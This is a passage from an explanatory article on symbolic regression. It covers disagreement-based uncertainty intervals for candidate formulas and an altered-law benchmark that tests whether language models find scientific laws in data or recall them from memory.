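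Their method keeps up to 24 candidates and turns the disagreement into a margin of error. It fits the constants to 80% of the training data and scores each formula by its fit and its number of constants. At each input x, it computes a final prediction ŷ(x), which is usually close to that of the best formula, and a spread σ(x), which measures how far the candidates' predictions are from ŷ(x). The other 20% of the training data set the scale. For each of those points, the method divides the actual error by the spread, and it then picks a number q that about 90% of these ratios don't exceed. The interval for a new input is

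ŷ(x) ± q·σ(x)

If q is 2, a spread of 0.01 gives a margin of ±0.02, and a spread of 0.5 gives ±1. The usual method, split conformal prediction, uses the same margin everywhere.

The team aimed for intervals that contain 90% of the true values, and counted a problem as a success if they contained at least 88% outside the training range. This table shows the share of successes among the 109 problems:

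| Source of the candidates | Same margin everywhere | Margin based on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR, 24 best formulas | 53% | 86% |
| Ensemble-SINDy | 26% | 62% |
| The team's search, without feedback | 58% | 83% |
| The team's search, with feedback on earlier fits | 53% | 92% |

LLM-SR is an earlier program in which a language model writes candidate formulas as code, and Ensemble-SINDy fits many versions of a SINDy model. The predictions within each row are identical, so the improvement comes entirely from the margins. Wider margins always cover more, but a score that also penalises width improved from 0.0154 to 0.0083 for LLM-SR. It got slightly worse for the team's own search without feedback.

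The method does not guarantee coverage outside the training range. The proof that such intervals contain 90% of new values assumes the new data and the calibration data are exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same source. Extrapolation breaks this assumption by definition. With LLM-SR's candidates, coverage still fell short on 15 of the 109 problems. A standard correction for shifted data made coverage worse on the team's development problems.

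The spread among candidate formulas isn't the probability that a formula is false, either. With 3,200 data points per problem, one formula usually scores well enough to get practically all the weight. The team had to flatten the weights until about eight formulas counted to get any disagreement. The candidates can also all agree and still be wrong. In one biology problem, the five leading formulas were the same function written in five ways. In the 1/r² experiment, Rocha and colleagues found that the disagreement within a group of ordinary networks was only 9% of their error at new distances, because ReLU networks all extrapolate in straight lines. Formulas built from one operator set could share a fault in the same way.

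Disagreement between candidate formulas is still useful for choosing a hold-out, because computing it requires no measurements from the held-out region. If all the candidates from the dark-matter search make similar predictions above δ = 1, success there can't favour one over the others. The team could have checked this before training a second network, then withheld halos on which the candidates disagreed.

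### Worlds with altered laws

When a language model returns a known law, it may have remembered the law instead of finding it in the data. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for this by changing the laws. They collected 118 problems from current research, each with a published formula, and first asked 14 language models to write the formula from only a description of the variables. All 14 models succeeded on 11 of the problems, and none succeeded on 46.

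The team then built a simulator for each problem. Each simulator followed a hidden law, a variant of the published formula with new structure, such as an extra term for how earthquake shaking weakens with distance. It also added noise based on the original data to make the results realistic. The models chose which inputs to measure, within a budget, and submitted a formula.

| Problems | Found at least the published form | Found the complete altered law |
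|---|---|---|
| The 11 formulas that every model remembered | 92% | 12–13% |
| The 46 formulas that no model remembered | 61% | 12–13% |

Remembering the published formula seems to have helped the models find the old part of the law but not the new part. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all 14 models found the published form and none found the altered one. They would all have received full marks on a benchmark that used only the published law. Across all the problems, the best model, GPT-6, found the complete altered law 42% of the time.

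Huang and colleagues also gave the models some real data, withheld the rest, and checked the submitted formulas against constraints from the scientific literature. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy on the withheld data, the more accurate one satisfied more of the constraints only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. In a nuclear-physics problem, one model's most accurate formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. Only some of these tests were extrapolations, so the 54% figure doesn't apply to extrapolation alone.

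PySR has no stored knowledge of physics, but the people who choose its operators and inputs do, and their choices could favor the known law. Altered laws can test for this too. In the 2020 particle experiments, the same method with the same operators recovered spring forces and a 1/r force in addition to ordinary gravity. This is good evidence that the operators and the network's structure didn't determine the answer in advance.

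Nobody has done this for the solar-system experiment, where the search's operators allowed only whole-number powers. Someone could simulate a solar system with a force proportional to 1/r^2.001 and run the same procedure. The search would almost certainly return an exponent of exactly 2, but Mercury's orbit in that simulation would turn by about 0.18° per revolution, or more than 20° over the 30 years of training data. The experiment would show whether comparing predicted orbits with the true ones is enough to detect a wrong exponent imposed by the operators.
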